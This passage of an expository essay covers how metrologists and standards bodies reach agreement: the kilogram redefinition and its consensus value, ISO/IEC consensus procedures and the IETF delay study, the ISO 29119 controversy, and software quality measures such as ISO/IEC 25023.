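| A | 10.00 | 0.02 | 41% | −0.030 ± 0.031 | 2.3 |
| B | 10.03 | 0.02 | 41% | 0.000 ± 0.031 | 0.0 |
| C | 10.10 | 0.03 | 18% | +0.070 ± 0.054 | 5.4 |

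The total is about 7.7 with two degrees of freedom. If the stated uncertainties were correct, χ² would exceed 5.99 only 5 percent of the time and 7.7 only about 2 percent of the time, so at least one laboratory has probably understated its uncertainty. C seems the most likely, but the test can't confirm this, because the table would be the same if C were right and A and B had both relied on the same faulty instrument.

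If nobody finds a mistake, the laboratories have several ways to go on:

| What they do | Reference value | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the weighted mean and accept the failed test | 10.030 | 0.013 |
| Leave C out of the mean but still report its result | 10.015 | 0.014 |
| Multiply every uncertainty by 1.96 | 10.030 | 0.025 |
| Add the same extra uncertainty, 0.044, to every result | 10.040 | 0.029 |

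The factor of 1.96 reduces χ² to 2, the expected value for two degrees of freedom. A factor of 1.14 would be enough to pass the test. The extra 0.044, whose square is added to the square of each stated uncertainty, also brings χ² to 2. Metrologists call it dark uncertainty because its source is unknown, though the scatter in the results suggests that it exists. It makes the three weights more equal, which moves the mean towards C. The laboratories could also omit the reference value and report only the difference between each pair of results. The arrangement permits this in exceptional cases, as the BIPM notes in a proposal to revise the rules.

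None of these choices is unreasonable, but they give reference values ranging from 10.015 to 10.040. Once the results are in, A and C can each see which choice makes them look better: leaving C out for A, and adding the extra uncertainty for C. This is a good reason to name the method in the protocol, before anyone has a result to defend. The pilot can still depart from the protocol if the participants and the committee confirm the choice.

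### Two routes to a new kilogram

The redefinition of the kilogram tested this practice on a much larger scale. Metrologists wanted to replace the International Prototype, a metal cylinder near Paris, with a fixed value of the Planck constant (h), a quantity from quantum physics that any well-equipped laboratory can use. Two kinds of experiment connect h to mass.

The first uses a watt balance, since renamed the Kibble balance after its inventor, Bryan Kibble. It holds up a weight with the magnetic force on a coil that carries a current I. The experimenter then moves the coil through the same magnet at speed v and measures the voltage U that this produces. Combining the two steps removes the strength of the magnet from the calculation:

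m = U I / (g v)

where g is the local acceleration due to gravity. Laboratories can measure U and I through quantum effects that involve h, which links the mass to h.

The second method counts atoms. Its users polish a crystal of nearly pure silicon-28 into a sphere of about one kilogram. The atoms sit in a repeating pattern of small cubes with edge a, with eight atoms to a cube, so a sphere of volume V contains

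N = 8V / a³

atoms. Lasers give V and X-rays give a. The experimenters multiply N by the mass of one atom, which other constants link to h, and then correct for crystal defects and for the thin layers of oxide and dirt on the surface.

Before the redefinition, laboratories ran both experiments backwards, working out h from a known mass. If the two methods gave different values of h, laboratories following the new definition would later issue kilogram standards with different masses.

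### Conditions set in advance

The CCM (2010) set conditions for redefining the kilogram. At least three independent experiments, covering both methods, had to reach a relative uncertainty of 50 parts per billion or better, and at least one had to reach 20. Their values had to be consistent at the 95 percent level of confidence. For a one-kilogram mass, these uncertainty limits are 50 and 20 micrograms (µg).

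Three years later the CCM (2013) restated the conditions, keeping the two limits and asking for "consistent values", but no longer specifying a level of confidence. It also required laboratories to validate the procedures for producing and passing on the new kilogram.

In a 2016 trial comparison, five laboratories determined masses with their experiments, and four of the five agreed within one standard uncertainty. CCM's *Report of the 16th meeting* (2017) records that someone asked why the agreement was so good, and Lars Nielsen, a Danish metrologist, answered that the participants in effect already knew what the results would be. Alan Steele of Canada's national laboratory, NRC, disagreed and described how rigorously NRC had produced its data. Nobody could establish afterwards who was right, which is a good argument for keeping participants blind to the expected answer.

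### The disagreement of 2017

New results then upset the agreement. A silicon sphere from a new crystal, which the German national laboratory PTB had supplied, gave a value of h about 29 parts per billion above the results from NRC and from Japan's silicon sphere. The new value's stated uncertainty was only 12 parts per billion. Wood and Pachucki (2017) wrote in *Report on the Meeting of the CODATA Task Group on Fundamental Constants* that the cause was "not yet obvious". The Canadian and American Kibble balances also disagreed with each other, so the split was not simply between the silicon-sphere and electrical methods.

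When the CCM met in May 2017, Nielsen took it through the figures. The most precise results together failed the chi-squared test at the 2.2 percent level. Three clearly independent ones, from NRC, NIST and the new crystal, failed at 0.15 percent. Nielsen presented three ways out, which resemble those in the invented example:

- **Exclude the new silicon result.** The rest would pass. But PTB and the Japanese laboratory trusted this result more than the earlier silicon ones, and CODATA, the international committee that recommends values for physical constants, hardly ever excludes data.
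- **Enlarge all the uncertainties by a factor of 1.53.** The new value of h would then be less certain than the one CODATA had published for 2014.
- **Use only the three independent results and enlarge their uncertainties by 2.55.** NRC's uncertainty, the smallest, would rise from 9 to 23 parts per billion, so no experiment would meet the limit of 20 any longer.

The last option shows how the conditions depended on each other. Results could meet the limits on uncertainty because their stated uncertainties were too small, and correcting those uncertainties could then put the results over the limits. Antonio Possolo, a statistician at NIST, said that the uncertainties needed much less enlargement to pass the test. Nielsen accepted this but replied that the experiments would then still disagree after the redefinition.

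Nielsen concluded that, without an adjustment, the laboratories had not strictly met the conditions on consistency and uncertainty, but that they had met them "in spirit". PTB held that they had not met the conditions. Its representative, Frank Härtig, showed that recommended values of h had moved since 1998 by the equivalent of 200 µg in a kilogram, and proposed a four-year delay. Possolo saw oscillation in the published measurements but no significant drift, and an American colleague said that errors in some older values could now be identified.

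PTB had the better case on the wording of the conditions. The argument for going ahead was more practical. Metrologists could keep the world's scales consistent even while the experiments disagreed. Steele proposed that, for the time being, laboratories all use an average, which the committee called a consensus value, instead of issuing their own kilograms. NRC was giving something up, since it had built its balance to produce the kilogram independently. Härtig still preferred to wait, but said a consensus including all the values could serve if waiting was impossible.

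The CCM (2017) recommended going ahead. It listed the 2013 conditions as met, but it had dropped the word "consistent" from the first, which now required only that three experiments "yield values" of the Planck constant. A few lines later, the committee admitted that the most recent precise results did not pass the chi-squared test.

CODATA fixed the value of the Planck constant, h, in September 2017. The data gave h with an uncertainty of 6 parts per billion but were "somewhat inconsistent", as Wood and Pachucki put it, so the task group increased the uncertainty to 10 parts per billion. In October, CIPM's *Proceedings of the 106th meeting* (2017) recorded that the agreed conditions had been met. The member states voted for the new definition of the kilogram in November 2018, and it took effect on 20 May 2019 with h set at exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds.

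So fixing the criteria beforehand did not bind the committee. Because the 2013 text had left "consistent" undefined, members who wanted to proceed could argue about which results to include and how much to enlarge the uncertainties. The 2010 wording, with its 95 percent level, would have made this harder. But PTB could still cite the published conditions, and the committee had to put the failed test on record. If the committee had written the criteria after seeing the data, it could have chosen ones that the data passed, and outsiders would have had trouble noticing.

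### The consensus value

The disagreement had practical consequences. *Dissemination of the Kilogram Following Its Redefinition* (Stock, Davidson and Fang, 2022) puts the differences at up to 70 µg if each laboratory had used its own experiment. One participant in the 2017 meeting compared this with the 83 µg that matters for calibrating the most accurate class of commercial weights.

For the first 20 months after h became exact, laboratories kept using the old cylinder. Its mass was still 1 kilogram, but now with an uncertainty of 10 µg, because the uncertainty in h had passed to the cylinder. Since February 2021 they have used the consensus value, which is the simple average of the last three comparisons. The CCM expresses it as the mass of the old cylinder.

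| In force from | Mass of the old cylinder | Results in the average (µg from 1 kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2021 | 1 kg − 2 µg | 0 (2014), +12 (2016), −19 (2019) |
| 1 March 2023 | 1 kg − 7 µg | +12 (2016), −19 (2019), −15 (2021) |
| 1 March 2026 | 1 kg − 12 µg | −19 (2019), −15 (2021), −11 (2024) |

The 2014 entry is a calibration against the cylinder itself, whose mass was then 1 kilogram by definition. Much of the downward movement comes from the averaging. The 2016 trial's result was about 30 µg above those of the later comparisons (CCM, 2022), and it dropped out of the average in 2026.

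The latest consensus value reflects a committee decision as well as measurements. *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram* (Stock and Davidson, 2026) gives the average of the three results as −14.9 µg. The CCM had agreed beforehand to review each change and, if necessary, limit it to 5 µg, so that the kilogram would not shift abruptly whenever a laboratory joined or rebuilt its apparatus. It therefore set the new value at −12 µg. The committee also chose an official uncertainty of 20 µg, rather than the 4.7 µg given by the three results alone, because the larger figure is typical of a mature experiment. Most users do not notice these adjustments, and the BIPM described the total shift up to early 2025, about 7 µg, as insignificant for them.

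### The 2024 comparison

The third comparison since the redefinition had ten participants: six with Kibble balances, one with a Chinese variant called a joule balance, and three with silicon spheres. *Key comparison of kilogram realizations* (Stock, Conceição and colleagues, 2026) lists the entry conditions. A laboratory needed an uncertainty below 200 µg, a peer-reviewed publication with a detailed uncertainty budget, and some evidence that it could reproduce its results. Each laboratory determined the mass of one or two kilogram weights and sent them to the BIPM, the pilot laboratory, which compared them with one another and with its own standards.

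One of the two Chinese weights gave a result 195 µg away from the other's. The Chinese laboratory checked its figures and found no anomaly, and nobody identified a clear cause. The BIPM and the laboratory agreed to leave the weight out, hypothesising that its mass had changed after the measurement in China. That may well have happened, but excluding the weight on that basis is a generous reading of a rule that requires a clear failure of the travelling item. The BIPM also left the result from Chinese Taipei out of the reference value because Chinese Taipei is an associate, not a member state.

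The remaining results passed the test, with a χ² of 5.5 against a limit of 16.9 on nine degrees of freedom. This pass is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because several laboratories have uncertainties of 35 µg or more and so add little to χ² even when their results are some way from the reference value. NRC, which has the smallest uncertainty, deviated from the reference value by 20.2 ± 19.8 µg, just outside its 95 percent range. The whole set also passed in the 2019 comparison, although the two most precise results disagreed.

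Those two came from NRC and PTB, and some of the gap between them has since been explained. PTB found that its analysis of X-ray data had underestimated the oxygen on the surface of its spheres. The correction made the surface layers about 14 µg heavier, and PTB concluded that the same fault had affected its results in 2019 and 2021. The gap fell from 50 µg in 2021 to 28 µg, with a combined uncertainty of 18 µg. NIST also investigated its balance and cut its dark uncertainty from 24.3 to 8.8 parts per billion. At least part of the scatter that the laboratories had covered with a consensus value therefore came from errors that could be found. A delay of four years from 2017 might not have been long enough to find PTB's error, since its faulty analysis was still in use in the 2021 comparison.

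An error common to several laboratories is harder to detect. The silicon experiments all rely on one measurement of the atomic spacing, made in Italy, which the chair of the CCM's mass group called a potential single point of failure. An error in that measurement would shift every silicon result in the same direction, and only comparison with the Kibble balances could reveal it.

The CCM has also set in advance the conditions for ending use of the consensus value. At least five experiments must have uncertainties of 40 parts per billion or better, agree with the reference value, and give consistent results in two consecutive comparisons. Three of them must reach 20 parts per billion, and the set must include two independent methods. The consensus value must also lie within 5 parts per billion of the latest reference value. The 2026 figures, −12 µg and −10.7 µg, already meet that last condition.

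The next comparison is due in 2027. In its 2025 report, the CCM expects the laboratories to meet all the criteria if the agreement holds. The committee has yet to decide whether they would then issue kilograms from their own experiments or continue with an "international mean kilogram".

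## How a standards committee decides that it has consensus

When the kilogram committee argued about whether its laboratories agreed, it could run a chi-squared test. Experts who write a documentary standard have to agree on wording and have no such test, so someone has to decide when they have reached consensus. In ISO and IEC, the committee's chair decides first, and the national bodies then vote.

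### From proposal to publication

The 21st edition of the *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026) sets out the procedure and is the first edition to give both organisations a single set of rules. A national body may join each committee as a participating member (P-member), which must vote and contribute to meetings, or as an observer, which may comment and attend. Each country has one vote. A working group writes the text. National bodies appoint most of its members, but the members are supposed to act in a personal capacity.

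| Stage | What happens | Time for votes or comments | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | P-members vote on whether to start | 12 weeks, or 8 if urgent | two-thirds of P-members voting, and experts from at least four or five of them |
| Working draft | the working group writes a text | none fixed | consensus in the group |
| Committee draft | committee members comment | 8 to 16 weeks per draft | consensus among P-members, as judged by the chair |
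| Enquiry draft | all national bodies vote and comment | 12 weeks | at least two-thirds of P-members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Final draft | all national bodies vote again | 6 weeks | the same |
| Publication | the central office corrects errors and publishes | within 6 weeks | – |

The count excludes abstentions and any vote against for which the national body gives no reasons. For the enquiry and final drafts, those reasons must be technical.

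The condition on P-members' votes stops countries that took no part in the work from pushing an enquiry draft through against those that did. Suppose 20 P-members split 13 to 7 in favour, and 20 other national bodies all vote yes. Only 7 of the 40 votes are negative, well under the limit of a quarter, but the draft fails because just 65 percent of the P-members support it. If only P-members vote, the limit on negative votes is the stricter condition, and the draft in effect needs three-quarters of the votes.

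The committee must respond to every comment, though it can reject them. If two or more P-members object to how the secretariat or chair wants to proceed, the committee discusses the draft at a meeting. A draft that passes the enquiry vote and needs no technical changes skips the final vote. Nobody can change the technical content at the final vote, and the committee holds any comments until the next review.

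At their default lengths, the voting and comment periods add up to 38 weeks. Committees spend most of the remaining time writing and arguing. The central office cancels a project that has not reached the final vote within 36 months, unless the committee obtains an extension of up to a year. Time spent testing a measurement method across laboratories doesn't count toward this limit. The limit is tight compared with past development times. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) cites an IEC report that put the average in 1991 at 87 months.

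A committee must review the first edition of a standard within five years and then confirm, revise or withdraw it. Each confirmation can last up to 12 years. Committees can also publish documents short of a full standard. A Technical Specification, meant for subjects still under development, needs approval from two-thirds of the P-members voting. A Publicly Available Specification needs only a simple majority and lasts at most six years. Competing specifications on the same subject may coexist.

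### What counts as opposition

ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement, with no sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important group with an interest in the standard. The committee must also try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments.

The committee's leaders must use their judgement to apply nearly every term in that definition. They decide case by case who the "concerned interests" are. Opposition counts as sustained only if people have expressed it at a minuted meeting and an important part of those interests maintains it. The leaders must then try in good faith to resolve it, but they don't have to succeed, and under the Directives sustained opposition is not a veto. If the leaders doubt that a revised committee draft has consensus, a two-thirds vote of the P-members may be enough.

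A national body can appeal within eight weeks. Appeals over drafts must concern a question of principle or a text that might damage the reputation of ISO or IEC, and work continues while the appeal is pending. Individual experts and outside groups cannot appeal directly.

That is a lot of discretion, but without it one participant could keep a committee from ever finishing by refusing to give way. Farrell and Simcoe quote a 2004 account saying that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, had found no good way to stop a lone objector from blocking progress while still hearing one who had a genuine point.

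### NIST's drafts and the law on consensus standards

When NIST writes guidance alone, its staff publish a draft, invite comments from anyone until a set date, revise the text and issue it, sometimes after a second round of comments. The centre's draft on uplift is going through this process. Commenters don't need to go through a national body or sit on a committee, so they can be heard much more easily than at ISO. But nobody votes, and NIST decides what to do with the comments.

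American law nevertheless favours standards written by committees. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 tells federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that writes its own standard instead must explain why to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Under OMB's Circular A-119, last revised in 2016, a qualifying body must be open, balance different interests, follow due process, hear appeals and work by consensus. The policy spares the government the cost of duplicating existing specifications, and spares suppliers from having to meet separate specifications for federal and other buyers.

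The American National Standards Institute has a stricter balance requirement than ISO. Under its rule, which Farrell and Simcoe quote, no single category of interest, such as producers or users, may form a majority of the body that decides. ISO and IEC leave it to each national body to take account of the relevant interests in its own country.

### Consensus as a war of attrition

Farrell and Simcoe model a committee that has to choose between two proposals. Each has a sponsor, who knows the quality of its own proposal but not of its rival's. The sponsors can't compromise or pay each other, so each just decides how long to hold out before conceding. If the winning proposal has quality q, its sponsor receives Wq and the loser Lq. Both prefer either standard to none, and both lose by waiting, but W is larger than L. The model's measure of vested interest is

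v = (W − L) / L

With v = 1, winning is worth twice as much as losing to a proposal of the same quality.

A sponsor with a better proposal has more to gain from winning and therefore holds out longer. The sponsor of the worse proposal concedes first, so the committee adopts the better standard even if none of its members can judge quality. The drawback is delay, which grows with v.

To see how large the cost can be, suppose that quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. When a sponsor with quality q concedes, the fraction of the standard's value that has survived the delay is then

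(1 − q²)ᵛ

If the proposals have qualities of 0.8 and 0.9 and v is 1, the sponsors waste nearly two-thirds of the value, leaving only 0.36, to get a standard of quality 0.9 instead of 0.8. The process works worst when both proposals are good, because both sponsors hold out for a long time and the choice between the proposals matters little.

Farrell and Simcoe therefore ask whether a neutral participant who knows nothing about the proposals could do better by picking one at random. In the same example, the average quality of the chosen standard, reduced for delay, is:

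| Vested interest, v | Hold out until one side concedes | Toss a coin at once | Hold out for a time, then toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

When vested interests are strong, even an immediate coin toss is better than waiting for agreement. Waiting for a while and then tossing is better still, because weak proposals drop out early, before the delay has done much harm. With v = 1, the best time to toss is when every sponsor whose proposal has a quality below one third would have conceded. Sponsors of weak proposals have no reason to hold out for the toss, because they would rather lose to a standard that is probably much better than win with their own.

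A committee is unlikely to toss a coin openly, but neutral voting members can serve the same purpose. Farrell and Simcoe also recommend reducing vested interests, for example through rules on patent licences. This cuts delay and still lets the better proposal win.

The model's weak point is its assumption that only quality makes a sponsor willing to wait. Farrell and Simcoe acknowledge that small firms often need a standard more urgently than large ones, so a war of attrition may favour whatever the large firms propose. If so, a long fight is poor evidence that the winning proposal was better. Real committees also compromise more than the model allows. The American hardness committee, for instance, dealt with complaints about slower testing by widening the permitted range of waiting times.

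### What commercial stakes cost the IETF

Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, measured this kind of delay at the IETF. Anyone can submit a draft there, committees do much of their work by email, and the chair decides when a committee has reached "rough consensus". In the early 1990s, the participants were academics, officials and company engineers. As the internet became commercial, the private sector's share of participants rose from roughly 50 percent in 1993 to over 80 percent by 2001.

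Simcoe collected 3,521 drafts submitted between 1993 and 2003 and focused on the 2,601 that were revised at least once. Simcoe measured commercial interest by the share of email domains on a committee's mailing list that belonged to companies, and calls this the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

If committees with more commercial participants take longer to agree, the cause could be conflict between companies or harder technical problems. The IETF offers an unusual way to separate the two, because it also publishes documents that are not standards, such as experimental ideas and advice on implementation. These go through the same review, often in the same committee, but the IETF doesn't endorse them, so companies have little reason to fight over them. If commercial participation slows only the standards, conflict is a more likely cause than technical difficulty.

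Simcoe found this pattern. Standards took 774 days on average, compared with 595 for the other documents, and the gap widened as companies joined. Each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to a standard, relative to the other documents. Participation grew by 30 points, which works out to 234 days, or about eight months.

The estimate falls to 5.4 days when Simcoe compares only documents from the same committee. Authors may also have moved contentious drafts off the standards track, which would hide some of the conflict. When Simcoe corrects for this by inferring each document's intended track from the wording of its first draft, the estimate rises to 12.3 days. Over 30 points, the delay would be between five and twelve months, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

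Conflict slowed work most on standards for new applications, where companies were still bringing out rival products. Drafts with academic or non-profit authors also took about five months longer in the main estimate, though the difference falls to three months and is no longer statistically significant when drafts are compared within committees. Simcoe suggests that such authors have less to trade. Unlike a company, a professor with a single proposal usually can't offer a patent licence or give way on one standard in return for support on another.

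### The campaign against ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119

At the IETF, participants disagreed about which standard to adopt. In 2014 a group of software testers objected to having a standard at all, and said the committee had declared consensus without them.

ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 sets out concepts, processes and documents for testing software. An ISO/IEC subcommittee developed it with the engineers' association IEEE. The trade magazine Professional Tester saw early drafts in 2008, and the first parts were published in 2013. In August 2014 the tester James Christie attacked the standard at a conference, and opponents started a petition to stop it. InfoQ (2014) reported that testers reacted mostly negatively and that Christie argued ISO had neither achieved consensus nor tried to.

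*How Not to Standardize Testing (ISO 29119)* (Bach, 2014) makes the fullest case. James Bach belongs to the "context-driven" school, which holds that good testing depends on the project and that no fixed set of procedures suits every project. The school had its own associations and conferences, and Bach had publicly debated Stuart Reid, the head of the working group, several times. The working group therefore knew about the school's opposition, and Bach thought it left the school out because the school would never have agreed. He compared this with a management class in which the rest of his group grew tired of arguing with him and declared consensus over his objections by no longer counting him as a member.

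In a comment on the same post, Christie argued that under ISO's definition of consensus, the working group could claim an absence of sustained opposition only if context-driven testers were not an "important part of the concerned interests". Christie added that the argument was circular if consensus covered only people who already wanted such a standard.

Opponents also suspected commercial motives. Reid replied that the seven editors came from a government department, a charity, two small testing consultancies, a mid-size one and a university, and that one was semi-retired. The tester Michael Bolton quoted this reply on the blog DevelopSense and checked it against public profiles. The editor at the charity had very recently left a large consultancy that sold services related to the standard. Reid's employer, which the list omitted, offered to help companies adopt it. By Bolton's count, six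 of the nine core members had ties to consultancies. These ties show a conflict of interest, but they don't show that the text was bad, and people who test software for a living are the obvious people to write a standard for it.

Defenders of the standard answered on procedural grounds. In *ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 Faces Objections*, Banks, writing as a member of the British panel that follows the working group, advised the objectors to take their case to their national bodies. Professional Tester added that no text could satisfy a demand for universal agreement. Bolton replied on DevelopSense that critics who had joined earlier efforts of this kind, including a certification scheme for testers, had their contributions ignored until they gave up. He also said that Reid had admitted having no evidence that the standard worked.

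If that is right, the working group's position was very different from that of a committee on Rockwell hardness, which can send the same steel block to several laboratories and see whether a new rule brings their readings closer together. The working group had no comparable result to show its critics, and ISO's approval thresholds are based on votes and do not require one.

ISO did not withdraw the standard. A proposal published by BSI to revise part 2 says that member bodies had agreed at the regular review to keep it, and that industry now uses it widely. The claim about wide use comes from the project's own supporters. IEEE (2022) lists a revised part 1, published in January 2022, as active.

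Under ISO's present rules, the working group's position would be stronger, because a petition is not opposition at a minuted meeting and the national bodies approved the text. But the testers were right that this approval did not show that testers agreed. The petition also had a more modest purpose, explained in another DevelopSense post, of putting opposition on record in case a lawyer or auditor later asked why a tester had not followed an "internationally agreed" standard.

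### Who is missing from the table

Committee work is expensive. Farrell and Simcoe cite an estimate that a medium to large company that uses technology, rather than selling it, spends about $50,000 a year on each standards organisation it joins. Everyone benefits from a good standard, including firms that don't attend, so the firms that attend tend to be those with a stake in a particular solution.

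Suppose that taking part in a committee costs $50,000, that a better test method would save each of 1,000 users $10,000, and that one supplier would gain $1 million if the committee chose the supplier's own method. The supplier will pay to take part, but no single user will, even though the users together have ten times as much at stake. Consumers, who gain even less individually, seldom take part.

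Context-Driven Testing's *Please sign the Petition to Stop ISO 29119* makes a harsher version of this argument, claiming that groups that profit from selling or teaching simple procedures can afford to dominate the committees. This can happen without bad faith, because people who sincerely believe in their method will also attend more often if their employer pays for the trip.

ISO and IEC try to lower the cost of taking part. Hosts may not charge for meetings and should offer remote access where they can. Outside organisations can take part through a formal liaison, without a vote, if they are non-profit and have their own consensus process. Journalists may not attend meetings, and participants may not comment publicly on what others said. The finished text usually costs money too, and one reader of Bach's post found a copy of 29119 priced at $194.

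Some critics choose not to take part, as many context-driven testers did. Their participation would have lent the result some of their authority even if they lost every argument. But because they stayed away, their objections didn't appear in the minutes, where the leadership looks for sustained opposition.

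## Software quality: agreed words, disputed measures

The subcommittee that published the disputed testing standard, 29119, also maintains the terms that ISO and IEC use to describe software quality. Engineers have largely accepted those terms but have agreed much less on numbers to go with them.

### Fifty years of lists

In the 1970s two groups of American engineers tried to break software quality into parts. Barry Boehm and colleagues published their model in 1976 and expanded it into a book in 1978, according to Galli, Chiclana and Siewe in *Software Product Quality Models, Developments, Trends and Evaluation*. James McCall and colleagues wrote another model for the US Air Force in 1977. Buglione's *Software Product Quality* (2014) compares these models with the later ISO models.

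McCall's model has 11 factors, such as reliability, and 23 criteria below them. One criterion can support several factors. Simple code, for example, counts towards reliability, ease of maintenance and ease of testing. When ISO and IEC issued their first model, ISO/IEC 9126, in 1991, they removed this overlap by assigning each sub-characteristic to only one characteristic. The standard set no requirements for software to meet, and a summary headed *ISO 9126* notes that it offered the sub-characteristics only as a suggestion in an annex.

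| Year | Model | Top level | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–78 | Boehm | 7 characteristics | separates how useful a program is now from how easy it is to maintain |
| 1977 | McCall | 11 factors | groups them by use, revision and transfer to other machines |
| 1991 | ISO/IEC 9126 | functionality, reliability, usability, efficiency, maintainability, portability | one international list |
| 2001 | ISO/IEC 9126-1 | the same six | adds "quality in use": effectiveness, productivity, safety, satisfaction |
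| 2011 | ISO/IEC 25010 | the six, some renamed, plus security and compatibility | security had been a part of functionality |
| 2023 | ISO/IEC 25010, second edition | the eight, two renamed, plus safety | covers hardware and data as well as software |

Some changes corrected the placement of sub-characteristics. Portability is about moving a program to another environment, but one of its sub-characteristics concerned whether programs can run side by side, which involves no move. *A Review of Software Quality Models for the Evaluation of Software Products* (2014) explains that such misplaced items were moved to compatibility.

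Other changes followed technology. Buglione argues that an attribute's place on the list depends partly on whose viewpoint the list's writers consider, and notes that touch screens changed what people expect of a usable program. The 2023 edition replaced "usability" with "interaction capability", "portability" with "flexibility" and, within reliability, "maturity" with "faultlessness". The committee has not fully settled the words. According to the introduction to its latest draft on measures, "accessibility" became two terms, inclusivity and user assistance, but a later note treats user assistance as the new name for accessibility.

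### From reliability to a formula

That draft is the revision of ISO/IEC 25023, the companion standard that supplies the measures. It appeared in January 2026 as ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2026). Together the two standards have three layers:

1. **Characteristic:** reliability, the ability to perform specified functions for a specified time without interruptions and failures.
2. **Sub-characteristic:** faultlessness, the ability to do so without fault in normal operation.
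3. **Measure:** the fault resolution rate, one of five measures of faultlessness.

The formula for the last is

X = A / B

where B is the number of reliability-related faults that people detected during development and operation, and A is the number they resolved. Most of the measures are ratios of this kind, and closer to 1 is usually better.

Suppose one team finds 40 faults in its product and fixes 36, for a score of 0.90. A second team tests a similar product much more thoroughly, finds 200 faults and fixes 170, for a score of 0.85. If both products began with 200 faults, the first team's product still contains 164 despite its higher score, while the second team's contains only 30. The draft warns that the values depend on how thorough the testing was, but the formula does not correct for this.

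People applying the draft may also change the formula if they give a reason. The draft's example is to count only the faults that users detect. If users reported 10 of the first team's 40 faults, and the team fixed 7 of those 10, its score would fall from 0.90 to 0.70. People applying the draft may also leave out recommended measures if they justify doing so. An annex marks some of the listed measures as having unknown reliability.

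A buyer who wants one figure for reliability then has to choose weights. Here are two invented products, scored on three of the draft's reliability measures:

| Product | Faults resolved | Availability | Data backed up | Average, equal weights | Average if backup counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Q | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

P wins with equal weights and Q wins if the buyer cares most about backups. Both calculations are compatible with the standard.

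Users also set the pass mark. ISO/IEC give no ranges for good or acceptable values, on the grounds that these depend on the type of software and its users' needs. This is sensible because a heart monitor and a card game should not have the same threshold for failures. But a buyer learns very little from a supplier's claim to have measured quality "according to ISO/IEC 25023" without also seeing the formulas, the weights and the target.

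### Two experiments with the old model

Al-Kilidar, Cox and Kitchenham (2005), in *The use and usefulness of the ISO/IEC 9126 quality standard*, reported an experiment that relied on 9126 and involved 158 final-year students of computer science and engineering. This was apparently the experiment that Al-Kilidar, Jeffery and colleagues, in *Planning an Empirical Experiment To Evaluate The Effects Of Pair Work*, had designed at the University of New South Wales to test whether pairs design software better than individuals. Students were to design two modules of a project management tool. The planners expected judgements of a design to depend on personal taste, so they chose the 9126 measures to make the assessment less subjective. They picked measures of functionality, usability and portability because the standard listed design documents as an input for those.

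Both the students and the experimenters found that the standard was ambiguous, lacked some quality characteristics and had overlapping measures. Al-Kilidar, Cox and Kitchenham concluded that 9126 was unsuitable for measuring the quality of designs, and that this cast serious doubt on the whole standard. The second conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the experiment dealt only with designs and most of 9126 concerns working software. Inexperience might explain the students' confusion, but it explains the experimenters' confusion less well.

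A smaller experiment had a more favorable result. In *Using the ISO/IEC 9126 product quality model to classify defects*, Vetro', Zazworka and colleagues (2012) took 78 defect reports from a commercial web application and asked three master's students and three experienced engineers, who were also co-authors, which quality characteristics each defect harmed. Each person classified 52 defects, so each defect had four raters. The experiment tested the model's words but not its formulas.

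The researchers measured agreement between pairs of raters with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed share of agreement, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The pairs scored between 0.21 and 0.61 on the six main characteristics, which researchers usually call fair to moderate, and between 0.13 and 0.49 on the sub-characteristics. Raters often confused suitability (whether a program has the right functions) with accuracy (whether those functions give the right results).

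For half of their defects, the raters also had extra guidelines, which the first author had written after a trial run. Agreement was lower with the guidelines, and all six raters said they were not very useful. The raters blamed the thin defect reports more than the standard, and they resolved most of their outright conflicts once they could talk to each other. Vetro' and colleagues conclude that the main characteristics are a solid foundation for classifying defects. That seems generous for agreement scores mostly below 0.6, but the result supports the weaker claim that trained people can use the top-level terms with some consistency and should be careful with the finer ones.

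### The objection from metrology

Alain Abran, a software engineer in Montreal, and several colleagues examined ISO 9126 as metrologists would. In *Identification and analysis of attributes and base measures within ISO 9126*, Desharnais, Abran and Suryn (2011) counted more than 250 measures in the standard, all calculated from 80 basic counts such as the number of functions or failures. The formulas were clear, but most of the things being counted had no precise definition. The standard never defined "function", which occurred in 38 of the measures. "Task" had half a dozen definitions across standards documents, from a sequence of computer instructions to whatever a person does to reach a goal. Of 31 attributes the researchers looked up, 19 had no agreed definition in any ISO or IEEE standard, and only one had a complete measurement procedure.

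As in the steel rod example, the definition of the measurand was incomplete. Two people counting the "tasks" in the same program can get very different totals without either making a mistake. ISO had in effect conceded this problem when it issued the parts of 9126 containing the measures as technical reports, because it did not consider them mature enough to be international standards. The 2026 draft is somewhat better. For instance, it specifies which faults count as reliability-related and suggests what a function could be.

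Another complaint is about arithmetic. In *Measurement and quantification are not the same*, Abran, Desharnais and Cuadrado-Gallego (2012) distinguish measurement from putting numbers on judgements without asking which calculations the numbers allow. Stevens's old warning about scales makes the same point, and it still applies. The 2026 draft suggests that users rate safety risks from 1 (no risk) to 7 (extreme harm that nobody can avoid) and says that they can compute a mean. A scenario with risks rated 1 and 7 then has the same mean as one with two risks rated 4, although the ratings convey only order. A sounder option, also in the draft, is to give the whole scenario its highest rating if any risk falls in a danger zone.

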